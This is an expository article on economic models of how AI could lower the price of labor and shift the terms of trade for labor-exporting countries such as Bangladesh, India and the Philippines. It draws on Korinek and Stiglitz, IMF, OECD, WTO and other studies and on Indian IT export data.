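No historical price data cover competition from machines whose cost keeps falling, so economists have used small models of the world economy to work out when AI would lower the price of labor and whether that price would recover.

### A country that sells only labor

Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University, a Nobel laureate, built the simplest of these models. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, treat the world as one economy that makes consumption goods from capital K and raw labor L:

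Y = K^a · L^(1−a)

Y is world output, and K includes machines and the education of skilled workers. In competitive markets, capital owners receive the share a of world output and workers receive the rest. One can also read a as the share of all tasks that capital does.

The poor country owns no capital. An hour of its labor makes one unit of a simple good, such as a sewn garment, which it exports to pay for imported consumption goods. Its terms of trade therefore equal what one more hour of labor adds to world output:

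terms of trade = (1 − a) · Y / L = (1 − a) · (K/L)^a

Output per hour in the export industry and total hours are constant in this model, so the net barter, single factoral and income terms of trade move together, and a fall in them is a real loss of income.

AI raises a, which has two opposite effects on the price of labor. The displacement effect is the loss to labor when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the gain to labor when cheaper production raises output and so the demand for the remaining work. Taking logarithms separates them:

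ln(terms of trade) = ln(1 − a) + a · ln(K/L)

A small rise in a changes the first term at the rate −1/(1 − a), which is the displacement effect, and the second at the rate ln(K/L), which is the productivity effect. The displacement effect wins, and the terms of trade fall, if

K/L < e^(1/(1−a))

For a = 0.333, the threshold is about 4.5. Firms use the new technology only if K/L is above 1, because otherwise it would produce less than the old one. When K/L is between 1 and about 4.5, an invention raises the world's income but makes the poor country poorer. The table shows what happens when a rises from 0.333 to 0.433, meaning that machines take over a tenth of all tasks.

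| | K/L = 2 | K/L = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| World output | +7% | +23% |
| Income of capital owners | +39% | +60% |
| Poor country's terms of trade and income | −9% | +5% |

Labor's share of world output falls from 66.7% to 56.7% in both columns. World output would have to grow by 17.6% to keep labor's total income from falling, which is a lot to expect from automating a tenth of all tasks.

A country that owns some capital earns back part of what it loses on labor. At K/L = 2, it breaks even with about 45% of the world's average capital per worker. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be among the winners for a similar reason. Their opposite example is a textile exporter that imports its food and whose people live close to subsistence, where a fall in the terms of trade could cause hunger.

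### What the threshold measures

Capital has no natural unit. If a statistician counts the same machines in units a quarter as large, K/L goes from 2 to 8, and the formula predicts a rise instead of a fall. This happens because "a rises by 0.1" describes a different invention in each set of units, so nobody can compare 4.5 with the capital per worker in national statistics. Korinek and Stiglitz note that the adoption threshold of 1 also depends on the units.

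The condition can be restated in terms of costs, which are in principle observable. When machines take over a small share of tasks, output rises by that share times the logarithm of the cost ratio, which is the cost of doing the tasks by hand divided by the cost of doing them by machine. In the model, output rises by the share times ln(K/L), so K/L corresponds to the cost ratio. At K/L = 2 a machine does the work for half of what people cost, and at K/L = 8 for an eighth. With a = 0.333, labor loses if the machine costs more than about 22% of what people cost and gains if it costs less.

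A machine that is only slightly cheaper than workers is thus worse for labor than a very cheap one. A program that answers customers' emails for 60% of a call center's price replaces the center's workers but saves the client little. At 2%, the client would have much more left to spend on other things, some of which take labor to make.

The 22% figure is probably too high. Because K includes education, raw labor's share of world output must be smaller than the two-thirds in the example. If it is one-third, the threshold is e^3, or about 20, and labor gains only from machines that cost less than 5% as much as people.

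The model also assumes that displaced workers can move to any remaining task, wherever the demand for it arises. A bank that saves on customer service may pay higher dividends, which its shareholders may spend on local services such as restaurant meals and home nursing. A former call center worker in Manila can't export those services, so part of the productivity effect may never reach a labor-exporting economy.

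### Time for capital to grow

All of these results hold the stock of capital fixed. But AI makes capital more profitable, by 39% in the first column of the table, so people build more of it, and a worker with more capital to work with is worth more. Korinek and Stiglitz assume that investment continues until the return on capital is back at its usual long-run level:

r = ρ + δ + η · g

Here ρ measures how impatient savers are, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how strongly growing consumption discourages saving. The invention changes none of them, so capital's rate of return ends up where it started. The rest of the gain has to go to labor, the only other factor.

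At K/L = 2, capital per worker eventually rises by 80%. The poor country's terms of trade first drop from 100 to 91 and then climb to 117. The fall is temporary, but the whole adjustment takes about 20 years if the invention adds 3% a year to the growth of capital per worker.

Labor's recovery depends on its being the only factor that people cannot produce more of. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore add a scarce factor N, which could be land or natural resources, with a share c of world output:

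Y = A · K^a · N^c · L^(1−a−c)

A is the general level of productivity. As capital accumulates, land becomes scarcer relative to everything else, and its owners take part of the gain. Labor loses even in the long run if

N/L < [(r / (a · A)) · e^(c(1−a)/(1−a−c))]^(1/c)

In terms of capital per worker, labor loses in the short run if K/L < e^(1/(1−a−c)). It loses permanently if K/L < e^(c/(1−a−c)), where K is at its long-run level before the invention. If c is zero, the long-run threshold is 1, so no technology worth adopting can permanently hurt labor. If a = 0.333 and c = 0.1, the short-run threshold is 5.8 and the long-run threshold is only 1.19, so labor loses permanently only from machines that cost more than 84% of what people cost. With c = 0.2, that figure is 65%.

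Scarce land alone is therefore a rather weak reason to expect a lasting fall, at least while people and machines do different tasks. If machines can do everything people do, wages depend on the cost of the machines, and in the long run the owners of land and resources receive all the gains from higher productivity. Another exception is if the new technology raises the long-run rate of return that savers require.

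Korinek and Stiglitz's result for resource exporters works the same way. Rich countries make consumption goods from skilled labor and imported resources, and AI helps them use fewer resources. The exporter's terms of trade and income fall unless the new method is much cheaper than the old one. How much cheaper it must be depends on the exporter's share of world output. If resources earn 10% of world output, the exporter gains only if the new method costs less than about 0.005% as much as the old one, so in practice it always loses. Oil exporters that import their food are the obvious example. Exporters of rare earth metals could do much better, because the new technologies may need more of those metals.

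### Robots as a separate kind of capital

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the same capital that replaces workers also makes the remaining ones more productive. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) at the International Monetary Fund separate these roles in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* They distinguish ordinary capital, such as buildings and trucks, from "robots", their term for all machines and software that substitute closely for people.

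The key number is the elasticity of substitution between robots and labor, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of robots, firms raise the number of robots per worker by σ%. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1% higher wage was associated with about 1.65% more industrial robots per worker. Estimates of σ for information technology in the United States range from 2.1 to 3.3. Alonso and colleagues run their model with values of σ from 1 to 3.

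In the model, the two regions have the same number of workers and differ only in general productivity, which is set so that income per head is 15 times as high in the rich region. Ordinary capital earns 35% of income in both regions, and robots earn 4% in the rich one. Savers require a return of about 4% a year, and ordinary capital and robots both wear out at 5% a year.

Firms use robots mostly where people are expensive. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region, it has ten times as many robots per worker at σ = 1 and a thousand times as many at σ = 3. With the model's actual income gap and σ = 3, robots earn only about 0.02% of the poor region's income. Better robots therefore do almost nothing for it directly. The AI revolution in this model is a doubling of the productivity of robots in both regions, and its long-run effects follow from the parameters above:

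| Elasticity σ | GDP per head, rich region | GDP per head, poor region | Income gap afterward (15 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5% | +5% | 15 times |
| 2 | +15% | +0.9% | 17 times |
| 3 | +39% | +0.1% | 21 times |

The poor region falls behind but doesn't become poorer in the long run. Its terms of trade cannot change because both regions make the same good.

The poor region can become poorer for a while during the transition. Better robots make investment in the rich region so profitable that savers in the poor region send their money there. If σ = 3, the poor region's capital stock shrinks for a long time, its GDP falls below its starting level, and its wages take longer to recover than those in the rich region. Its savers later earn interest on what they lent, so the region eventually consumes more than it produces. If the poor region closes its borders to capital, it avoids most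 of the slump but gives up that later income.

*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) finds a similar early setback in a different model. In it, emerging and developing economies adopt AI late and pay more for capital in the meantime. A country could thus lose years of growth because of AI without any change in its export prices.

### A permanent fall in the price of unskilled work

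Alonso and colleagues add a second good and two kinds of workers to their model so that prices can move. Skilled workers, those with more than secondary education, are 30% of the workforce in the rich region and 2% in the poor one. Skilled labor earns 35% of the value of the first good but 25% for the second, simpler good. Robots replace only unskilled workers. The poor region makes only the simpler good and exports part of it, while the rich region makes both.

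When robots improve, firms need fewer unskilled workers, whose wages fall relative to those of skilled workers. The simple good uses more unskilled labor and robots than the other good, so its relative price falls. That lowers the return on investing in the poor region, which makes only the simple good and ends up producing less of it, while the rich region produces more. The journal version, *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (2022), keeps the conclusion that the poor region's terms of trade, and with them its GDP, may fall permanently.

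With σ = 3 and the parameters above, a doubling of robot productivity lowers the poor region's terms of trade by about 3% and its GDP, measured in the rich region's good, by about 4%. GDP in the rich region rises by about 20%. The fall in the terms of trade is small compared with movements in commodity prices, which often change by more than that in a year. But in the same equations, a tenfold increase in robot productivity cuts the terms of trade by almost a fifth.

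The price does not recover here even after capital has had time to accumulate fully, which seems to contradict Korinek and Stiglitz's two-factor result. The difference is that skilled labor is fixed in supply and robots make it more valuable, so it absorbs the gain as land does in the three-factor model. The fall would be smaller if poor countries could train enough skilled workers. Alonso and colleagues recommend this but admit that it is difficult.

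### Who owns the machines?

Korinek and Stiglitz give the poor country no capital. In Alonso and colleagues' model, the poor country's households can buy claims on the rich region's robots, but they start with none. Both assumptions are close to the truth for AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, describes computing power and the leading model companies as concentrated in a few rich countries.

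Owning more of the machines would raise a poor country's income, but it wouldn't restore the price of its exports. If Bangladesh's government held shares in chip makers, the dividends could pay for imports while the price of a shirt kept falling. Garment workers would benefit only if the government passed the money on to them.

*What will AI do to global inequality*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a skill-rich North and a South with mostly unskilled workers. AI replaces skilled work, which narrows the wage gap between them. But the North owns 80% of AI in the main scenario, and the profits widen the gap in total income. The South would need about two-thirds of the world's AI profits to prevent this, and according to the post it now owns a low single-digit percentage of AI capital. The result depends on AI companies keeping high profits. If competition drives the price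 of AI down to the cost of running it, the gains go to whoever uses it.

### Would adoption help?

Poor countries have so far used less AI than rich ones. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* (2026) puts adoption in middle-income countries at a quarter of the rate in high-income ones, with low-income countries barely starting. In developing economies, almost all the value from using AI arises among a small group of professionals, according to *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an IMF study of usage data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But AI use in poorer countries may grow quickly, as the use of industrial robots did. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, mostly because of China.

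The two models explain low adoption differently. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, adoption is impossible because all the capital is abroad. In Alonso and colleagues' model, poor countries could use robots, but cheap labor makes this unprofitable. The second explanation fits sewing well but software less well, especially for an employer competing with programmers elsewhere, because an AI subscription costs little even next to an Indian programmer's salary.

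Adopting AI would not necessarily protect a country's terms of trade. If Bangladeshi factories install sewing robots, the extra shirts push the price down further, as in Samuelson's case of a country that becomes more productive in its own export industry. Workers also might not share the productivity gain. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing country whose exporters buy AI from abroad every year. Cheaper AI raises their demand for formal workers if the elasticity of substitution is below one and lowers it if the elasticity is above one. The country also has to pay foreign suppliers for the AI, and Levy Yeyati's *Burning the Bridge* (2026) focuses on this cost.

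An International Labour Organization and World Bank study, as reported by Dawn, predicts that AI will disrupt developing economies before it raises their productivity. Workers whose jobs AI could automate often already have internet access, while many of those it could help do not. Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that catching up depends less on access to AI than on the ability to use it to raise productivity.

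### Skilled or unskilled work first?

In Alonso and colleagues' model, the permanent fall in the poor region's terms of trade depends on robots replacing unskilled workers. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price of the simple good would rise and the region's terms of trade would improve. The assumption has some support for physical robots. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found in data from advanced economies that industrial robots reduced the employment share of only low-skilled workers.

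Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, mostly does office work. It puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Taken at face value, these figures imply that AI would shift prices in favor of labor-abundant countries. It would lower the prices of rich countries' exports, such as software, design and finance, so labor-abundant countries could buy more of them with each shirt they export.

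The 4.5% is an average that includes farmers and street vendors, who export little, whereas the terms of trade depend on the work that goes into exports. A garment exporter sells work that current AI can hardly do, so its terms of trade could improve until capable sewing robots become cheap. India and the Philippines sell office work, which belongs with the skilled good in Alonso and colleagues' model even though its workers earn little by American standards. AI that replaces this work lowers the price of their exports. In these models, the countries with more educated export workers are therefore at risk first. Estimating the size of any country's loss requires simulations with real countries and industries, such as the OECD's *AI meets trade* (2026).

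## Which countries would lose on prices, and would cheaper imports make up for it?

In *AI meets trade*, Francesco Filippucci and four co-authors from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab simulated how ten years of AI use would change incomes and prices around the world. In their central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head in OECD countries. Export prices fall much further in some countries than in others because countries export very different things.

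### From tasks to export prices

The economists first estimate how much AI raises productivity in each industry:

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks AI can speed up × increase in the share of firms using AI

The assumed gain per task is 30%, the average of the most precise results from experiments with workers. Individual experiments range from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. The share of tasks comes from ratings of what language models could do in 2023. A task counts if a model, or software built on top of one, lets a person do it at least 50% faster. On a narrower measure that leaves out the extra software, the share is 52% in IT services and 48% in finance. The spread of AI is modeled on earlier technologies. In the central scenario, firms adopt it as they adopted computers and the internet, which about 40% of American firms used ten years after a user-friendly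 version appeared.

If AI can speed up 60% of an industry's tasks and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 7.2%. If AI can speed up 10% of tasks and the share of firms using it rises by 25 points, productivity rises by 0.75%. Projected ten-year gains range from about 1% in farming, fishing and wood products to more than 10% in finance, IT and professional services.

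The economists then put these gains into a model of world trade with 76 countries and 45 industries. They fitted it to the OECD's input-output tables for 2019, which record what each industry buys from every other industry at home and abroad. Buyers in the model treat a Turkish car and a German car as similar but not identical, so they shift some orders to whichever gets cheaper. Workers can move to another industry, but machines and buildings can't. Prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market.

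Prices fall most in the industries that gain most, which are finance, IT, professional services, telecommunications, and publishing and broadcasting. They fall least in farming, fishing, construction and simple manufacturing such as textiles. The five most exposed industries make up about three-quarters of Luxembourg's exports, about 40% of Britain's, Ireland's and Israel's, and nearly 30% of India's. Import baskets are more mixed than export baskets, so import prices fall by similar amounts in most countries. Whether a country's terms of trade rise or fall therefore depends largely on what it exports.

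The economists publish results only for OECD and G20 countries, because their adoption estimates for the others are crude. That leaves out Bangladesh, Vietnam and the Philippines, but a rough calculation still shows the direction of the effect. It assumes that prices fall by 10% in the five exposed industries and by 1% in all others, and that the exposed industries supply 15% of every country's imports.

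| Exporter | Exposed share of exports | Export prices | Import prices | Terms of trade (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain or Israel | 40% | −4.6% | −2.4% | 97.7 |
| India | 30% | −3.7% | −2.4% | 98.6 |
| A country that sells only garments | 0% | −1.0% | −2.4% | 101.4 |

Bangladesh would probably gain less than the figure in the last row, because it spends more on importing cotton, fuel and machines than software or legal advice. If exposed industries supplied 5% of its imports, its terms of trade would rise by about 0.5% in ten years, too little to notice.

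This kind of AI therefore first lowers the prices of what rich countries and India sell. India resembles the poor country in Korinek and Stiglitz's model much more than Bangladesh does.

### Why falling export prices can come with rising income

India's terms of trade fall in the rough calculation, yet *AI meets trade* projects that AI will add between 0.4 and 1 percentage point a year to India's income growth, depending on the scenario. Income can grow because exporters produce more per hour, as Mill argued for Germany. If an 11% rise in output per hour in the exposed industries lowers their prices by 10%, output per hour across all of India's exports rises by about 4%. The net barter terms of trade then fall from 100 to 98.6, while the single factoral terms rise from 100 to about 102.6.

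The economists split each country's gain into three parts. The first comes from cheaper goods and services that the country makes for itself. The second comes from cheaper imports, including parts and services that reach households inside other products. The third, which they call the allocation effect, is the gain or loss from selling more or less on world markets as relative prices change. Cheaper imports are worth roughly 3 to 4% of income over the decade in Luxembourg and Ireland, and 1 to 1.5% in Latvia, Greece, Mexico and Colombia. For some Latin American countries, that is more than half of the total gain. But Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica lose some of this gain because countries that adopt AI faster undercut them.

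India's place among the winners depends on an uncertain estimate of how many of its firms use AI. Based on the country's internet access, skills and research, the economists predicted that 0.04% of Indian firms use AI in their core business. Several surveys suggest that AI use is about 50% more common among Indian firms than American ones, which would put the Indian share at 9.3%. The economists mostly rely on the higher figure. If the lower one is closer to the truth, India's exporters would face falling world prices without the productivity gains to offset them.

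### If one country does not adopt

To measure how much a country would gain from cheaper imports alone, the economists ran the model once for each country, with AI switched off there and spreading everywhere else. In these runs, the median OECD country gains only about 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3% after ten years.

Imports get cheaper, as before, but the country's own firms now compete with rivals whose costs have fallen. Suppose the rivals' prices fall by 10%, and buyers reduce their orders from a firm by about 5% for each 1% it becomes more expensive than its rivals. A firm that keeps its old price then loses about 41% of its sales. To win back orders, it has to lower its price and therefore its workers' pay, and the pay cut cancels most of what workers save on imports.

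Countries whose exports are highly exposed lose the most. Britain, with its large financial industry, and Israel, with its IT services, lose about 0.2 percentage points a year from reduced competitiveness, which is about a quarter of what they would gain by adopting AI along with everyone else. Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia also lose a lot, because buyers can easily switch between suppliers of oil or ore.

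A garment exporter should lose less by not adopting AI, since this kind of AI hardly lowers the costs of rival garment factories. An outsourcing firm in Manila could lose much more.

Firms in lagging countries may also learn about AI from the foreign companies they buy from. When the economists set the strength of this effect to match how inventions spread between countries in patent data, the results changed little. They also tried making it about six times stronger, so that Latin America would not fall so far behind the weakest adopters in Europe. Mexico's gain then tripled because of its close trade with the United States. The stronger setting reflects their judgment of what seems realistic rather than an estimate.

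### What the model leaves out

The model is a poor guide to outsourcing because it assumes that AI lets a firm get more from its own workers and equipment, but doesn't let it use fewer of the inputs it buys from others. For an American bank, a call center in Manila is a bought input. The model therefore largely excludes the case in which the bank replaces the call center with software, which is Samuelson's case of progress in the customer's own country.

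The other simplifications push in different directions for different exporters:

| What the model assumes | Exporters of office work (India, the Philippines) | Garment exporters (Bangladesh) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade patterns of 2019 | Understates their exposure if digital trade has grown, though new trade barriers work the other way | Little effect |
| AI with the abilities of 2023 | Export prices should fall further | Imports should get cheaper still |
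| No advances in robots | Little effect | Export prices could fall more than imports |
| No return of work to rich countries | Overstates demand for their exports | Overstates demand for their exports |
| Displaced workers all find other work | Understates the loss of income | Little effect until factories automate |
| No payments to AI suppliers | Overstates the gain from adopting AI, and how far rivals can cut prices | Imported services should get cheaper by less |

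The second row probably matters most for office work, since AI can now do far more of it than in 2023. The formula also assumes that AI helps a person work 30% more productively. If a program instead does the whole task for a tenth of the cost, the saving is 90%. With 60% of tasks exposed and adoption up by 40 percentage points, costs fall by about 21.6% instead of about 7%.

The assumption that everyone finds work affects prices as well as incomes. In the model, wages in a struggling industry can fall until its workers have moved elsewhere. Where pay can't fall much further, exporters can't cut their prices as far, so they lose orders instead. The net barter terms of trade could then look healthy while the income terms of trade, which also depend on export volume, collapse.

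### Larger estimates from the WTO

*Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, by the World Trade Organization economists Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, projects larger gains from AI. In its simulations, AI makes world trade 34 to 37% larger and world GDP 12 to 13% larger by 2040 than they would be without it. Over 15 years, that is about 0.8 percentage points of extra GDP growth a year, close to the top of the range for single countries in the OECD's central scenario. The gains are larger partly because the WTO's model lets AI reduce the cost of trading, which *AI meets trade* leaves out, and partly because AI services themselves become a large traded product.

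The three main WTO scenarios differ in how far poorer countries catch up. If the present gaps in digital infrastructure and policy remain, AI raises GDP in low-income economies by 8%, or about 0.5% a year. If these economies halve the gaps and also move closer to the best producers' productivity in AI-assisted work, the gain is 15%, or about 0.9% a year. Gains in rich countries hardly change. The more favorable scenarios also assume the spread of simpler AI tools that help low- and medium-skilled workers more than specialists. Part of the extra gain therefore comes from a different kind of AI, and better policy alone might not be enough for poor countries to achieve it.

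*Through the looking glass* (Bekkers and Kalachyhin, 2025), a related WTO working paper, finds that skilled workers' pay falls relative to other workers' pay, while the owners of capital receive a larger share of income. The fall in skilled workers' relative pay should favor a country that sells shirts and buys software, as do the price changes in the OECD model.

Real GDP is a poor guide to gains from trade when prices move a lot, because it values output at constant prices and so leaves out what a country loses when its exports become cheaper. If AI raises GDP by 8% in a country that exports 30% of its output, but its terms of trade fall by 5%, the country loses roughly 1.5% of its income and its people can buy only about 6.5% more. Forecasts of more trade have the same weakness, since a country can export more and earn less for each unit.

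The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, based its estimates on an International Monetary Fund index that scores 174 countries on how ready they are for AI, counting digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI raising American productivity by 0.5% a year for a decade. Output in advanced economies then rises by over 2 percentage points more than in emerging ones. If every country halves its distance from the United States on the index, the difference shrinks to less than 1 percentage point. In this simulation, as in the OECD result, a country's own use of AI matters more than what it can gain from other countries' use.

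### Paying for imported agents

A country that does adopt AI usually has to buy it from abroad. Levy Yeyati's *Burning the Bridge* includes that cost, which the OECD model leaves out. Its model has industries that can sell abroad, local services such as accounting that AI agents from foreign companies can partly perform, and services such as care that only people can provide. Wages can fall only to a floor, below which people stop offering paid work. Once wages reach that floor, any further displacement leaves people idle.

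The supplier and the buyer divide the saving between them. Without taxes, the price of an agent's work is

price = s · (cost of human work) + (1 − s) · (supplier's own cost)

where s is the supplier's bargaining share. Suppose people do a job for $10 and an agent can do it for $1. With s = 0.15, the supplier charges $2.35, and with s = 0.66 it charges $6.94.

Levy Yeyati then asks when handing a little more work to agents would reduce the country's value added at constant prices. With wages at the floor and Brazil's 2014 accounts as the starting point, handing over more work in local services reduces value added whenever s is above about 0.15, however cheap the agents are to run. In industries that can sell abroad, the threshold is about 0.66. With Mexico's accounts, the thresholds are 0.17 and 0.45.

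The thresholds apply to an agent's price rather than its running cost, because even an agent that costs nothing to run is priced at s times the cost of human work. Brazil's economy gains from using an agent in local services only if its price is below about 15% of the cost of human work, while in export industries the limit is about 66%. A firm gains as soon as the agent is even slightly cheaper than its staff, so firms will often switch when this leaves the country worse off.

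The large gap between the two thresholds comes from foreign exchange. If an accounting firm in São Paulo replaces staff with a foreign agent, its customers still pay in Brazilian currency, so other industries have to earn the dollars to pay the supplier. If an exporter does the same, its costs fall, it sells more abroad, and the extra sales help pay for the agent.

In the model, Brazil's national income falls by 4.6% if agents take over a tenth of the tasks in local services. The fall is the same whatever the agents cost, because firms spend the same amount on each task and buy more agent work when it is cheap. Local services also get cheaper, which helps consumers. Consumption still falls by about 2.1% if agents cost half as much as people, but it rises by 0.7% if they cost a tenth as much.

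Handing a tenth of the tasks in export industries to AI agents that cost half as much as people raises income by 3.8% and consumption by 2.6%, as long as there are idle workers to hire. If the agents cost 80% as much as people, income falls by 2.8%.

But these exporters sell their extra output at an unchanged world price, a generous assumption if call centers everywhere buy the same AI agents. Levy Yeyati separately calculates the effect of a fall in the export price. With wages at the floor, each 1% drop cuts Brazil's income by about 2.4% and its consumption by about 1.3%, because exporters that can't lower pay produce less. A drop of about 1.5% would cancel the 3.8% gain in income, and a drop of about 2% would cancel the gain in consumption.

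The exact thresholds are not reliable for Bangladesh or the Philippines, because Brazil and Mexico export a good deal besides cheap labor and nobody has measured suppliers' bargaining shares. The results also depend heavily on the wage floor. Where pay starts well above it, wages can fall further before anyone loses paid hours, and in some of Levy Yeyati's cases consumption then doesn't fall at all. The ranking of the two sectors is more reliable than the numbers, since it holds for any economy that fits the model.

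Spending on foreign AI agents won't show up in the terms of trade. If an outsourcing firm still charges $100 but now pays $30 of it to a foreign AI company, its export price is unchanged, but only $70 is left for local pay and profit, as with the phone assembler that depends on imported parts. Price statistics would also miss the first purchases of agents, because a new import has no earlier price to compare with.

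### When the supplier can set its price

Buyers may pay more later than they do at first. In a second part of the model, Levy Yeyati lets skills fade when people stop using them. Suppose the supplier's share is 0.3 and the agent costs $1 to run. While people can still do the job for $10, the price is $3.70. If the experienced staff have left and rebuilding the team would raise the cost to $14, the supplier can charge $4.90 when the contract comes up for renewal. This happens when many firms let the same skills go, so no single firm can prevent it, but a rival supplier can if customers can switch cheaply.

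In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model how a foreign company with market power would set prices if it were a country's only supplier of AI. The company can charge a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee to every firm that adopts AI. The usage fee raises the cost of each product. The access fee makes it more expensive to run a firm, so fewer firms survive and customers have less choice. The money from both fees leaves the country.

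In their model, the change in national welfare is the product of three ratios:

welfare with AI / welfare without AI = (c₀ / c₁)^α · (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) · (Y₁ / Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ−1))

Here c₀ and c₁ are unit costs before and after AI adoption, Y₀ and Y₁ are national income before and after, F is a firm's fixed cost without AI, and φ is the access fee. The share of spending that goes to the industry using AI is α, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms. Suppose α is 0.5, σ is 5, AI lowers unit costs by 20%, and the access fee raises fixed costs by 25%. The country is then better off only if its income falls by less than about 7%. Without the fee, the limit would be about 9%.

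The company's prices are limited because a firm adopts AI only if that is more profitable than hiring people. When other firms adopt AI, the people they replace push wages down, which makes hiring more attractive and reduces what the company can charge. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist would usually charge as much as this limit allows and use both fees. If a government caps one fee, the company raises the other.

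Displaced workers can lose twice in this model, a result Athey and Scott Morton call a "double harm". Cheap AI first pushes them into lower-paid work. If the AI supplier later raises its price, their old jobs don't come back, because AI is still cheaper than people, but everything made with AI gets more expensive. In ordinary trade models, a higher price for a machine would help the workers it replaced.

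Neither industry in Athey and Scott Morton's model exports anything. They leave falling prices for labor-intensive exports to later research, but expect that these would make the problems worse. They also warn that worldwide adoption of AI could lower the prices of what AI-using industries sell abroad, so a country could not easily solve its problems by exporting more. A labor exporter would then earn less for each unit it exports while paying a new bill abroad.

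So far AI has been getting cheaper. The list price of running a model with the abilities of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited by Levy Yeyati. After allowing for quality, models became about 80% cheaper over two recent years, according to *AI meets trade*. If AI prices keep falling, the terms of trade of every country that imports it will improve. But a low price per token doesn't mean that a finished task is cheap, because an agent may use a great many tokens. And if a supplier's costs fall faster than its prices, the supplier keeps more of the savings.

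### Dearer chips, metals and power

AI also uses physical goods that labor exporters import. World trade in chips, computing equipment, critical minerals and other goods that make AI possible reached $2.3 trillion in 2023, according to Bacchetta and colleagues. *AI meets trade* leaves out the effect of this demand on relative incomes. If demand from data centers raises the price of memory chips, phone makers pay more too. Suppose the $100 phone in the earlier example, with $80 of imported parts, contains $10 of memory. If the price of memory doubles, the parts cost $90. An assembler that can't raise its price then has $10 left for local pay and profit instead of $20. If parts are its only imports, its terms of trade fall from 100 to 88.9. If the brand that ordered the phone pays the extra $10, the assembler keeps its $20 and its terms of trade fall only to 97.8.

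Data centers could affect copper and electricity prices in a similar way. Bangladesh's power plants may compete with American data centers for gas, turbines and copper cable, even though its garment factories don't use the same electricity supply. Garment exporters sell none of these things, so any price increase would worsen their terms of trade, with no offsetting gain on exports. That loss could outweigh the gain of about 0.5% that cheaper services might bring, because Bangladesh spends much more on imported fuel and materials than on imported services.

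Not every labor exporter would lose from the boom. Gambacorta and colleagues report that AI has already fueled a surge in exports of semiconductors and computing equipment from several emerging economies. Vietnam and the Philippines both export electronics, so stronger demand can raise their export prices along with the prices of parts. How long these price changes last depends on supply. Chip makers can build more factories within a few years, so high chip prices would probably worsen importers' terms of trade only temporarily. Mines and power grids take longer to expand, and prices for what they supply could stay high as long as AI investment grows faster than they do.

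## What has AI done so far to the price of traded services?

India has about 36% of the world market for outsourced IT and office work, according to Betai and Chen's *Automation without Borders* (2026). If AI has started to lower the price of such work, the effect should be easiest to find there. But clients and suppliers keep most prices private, so the public evidence is mainly revenues, which depend on the amount of work sold as well as its price.

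### Why India's revenue can rise while prices fall

The Reserve Bank of India's annual survey of software exporters, published on September 18, 2026, put exports at $239.3 billion for April 2025 to March 2026, as reported in IANS's *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (2026). That total includes about $17.9 billion of business that Indian companies' foreign subsidiaries did in their local markets. Without it, exports rose 8.2% to $221.4 billion, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026).

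| Exports, $ billion | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 131.3 | 147.0 | +12.0% |
| Software products | 6.8 | 6.4 | −6% |
| Back-office services | 55.8 | 56.0 | +0.4% |
| Engineering services | 10.8 | 12.0 | +11% |
| Total | 204.7 | 221.4 | +8.2% |

Back-office services, such as call centers and claims processing, are the only large category that stopped growing. If their price had risen by 3%, roughly in line with ordinary inflation, the volume of work would have fallen by about 2.5%.

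Brokers think AI is reducing listed Indian IT companies' revenue from existing contracts by letting clients pay less, an effect the brokers call revenue deflation. Nomura expects it to cost the companies 3 to 4% of revenue in the year to March 2027 and thinks the pressure could begin to ease within two or three quarters, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Kotak expects a loss of 3 to 3.5% a year until 2028. Systematix thinks AI could put more pressure on the prices of traditional services in the near to medium term, even as demand for AI projects grows, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026).

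Clients are asking for much larger cuts than these estimates suggest. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026), a Reuters report, cites the head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian firm, as saying that clients want the same work faster and for 25 to 30% less. At those prices, an hour of programming would earn as much as before only if programmers finished 33 to 43% more work in that hour.

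Revenue can still grow when prices fall, because it is price multiplied by quantity. If the price of finished work falls by 3.5% and revenue rises by 8.2%, the quantity sold has risen by about 12%. This is only an illustration, since Nomura's estimate is for the year after the Reserve Bank's figures and covers only some of the exporters. More recently, India's exports of all services grew by 13.7% in August 2026 and 7.2% in September from a year earlier, according to webindia123's *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September* (2026).

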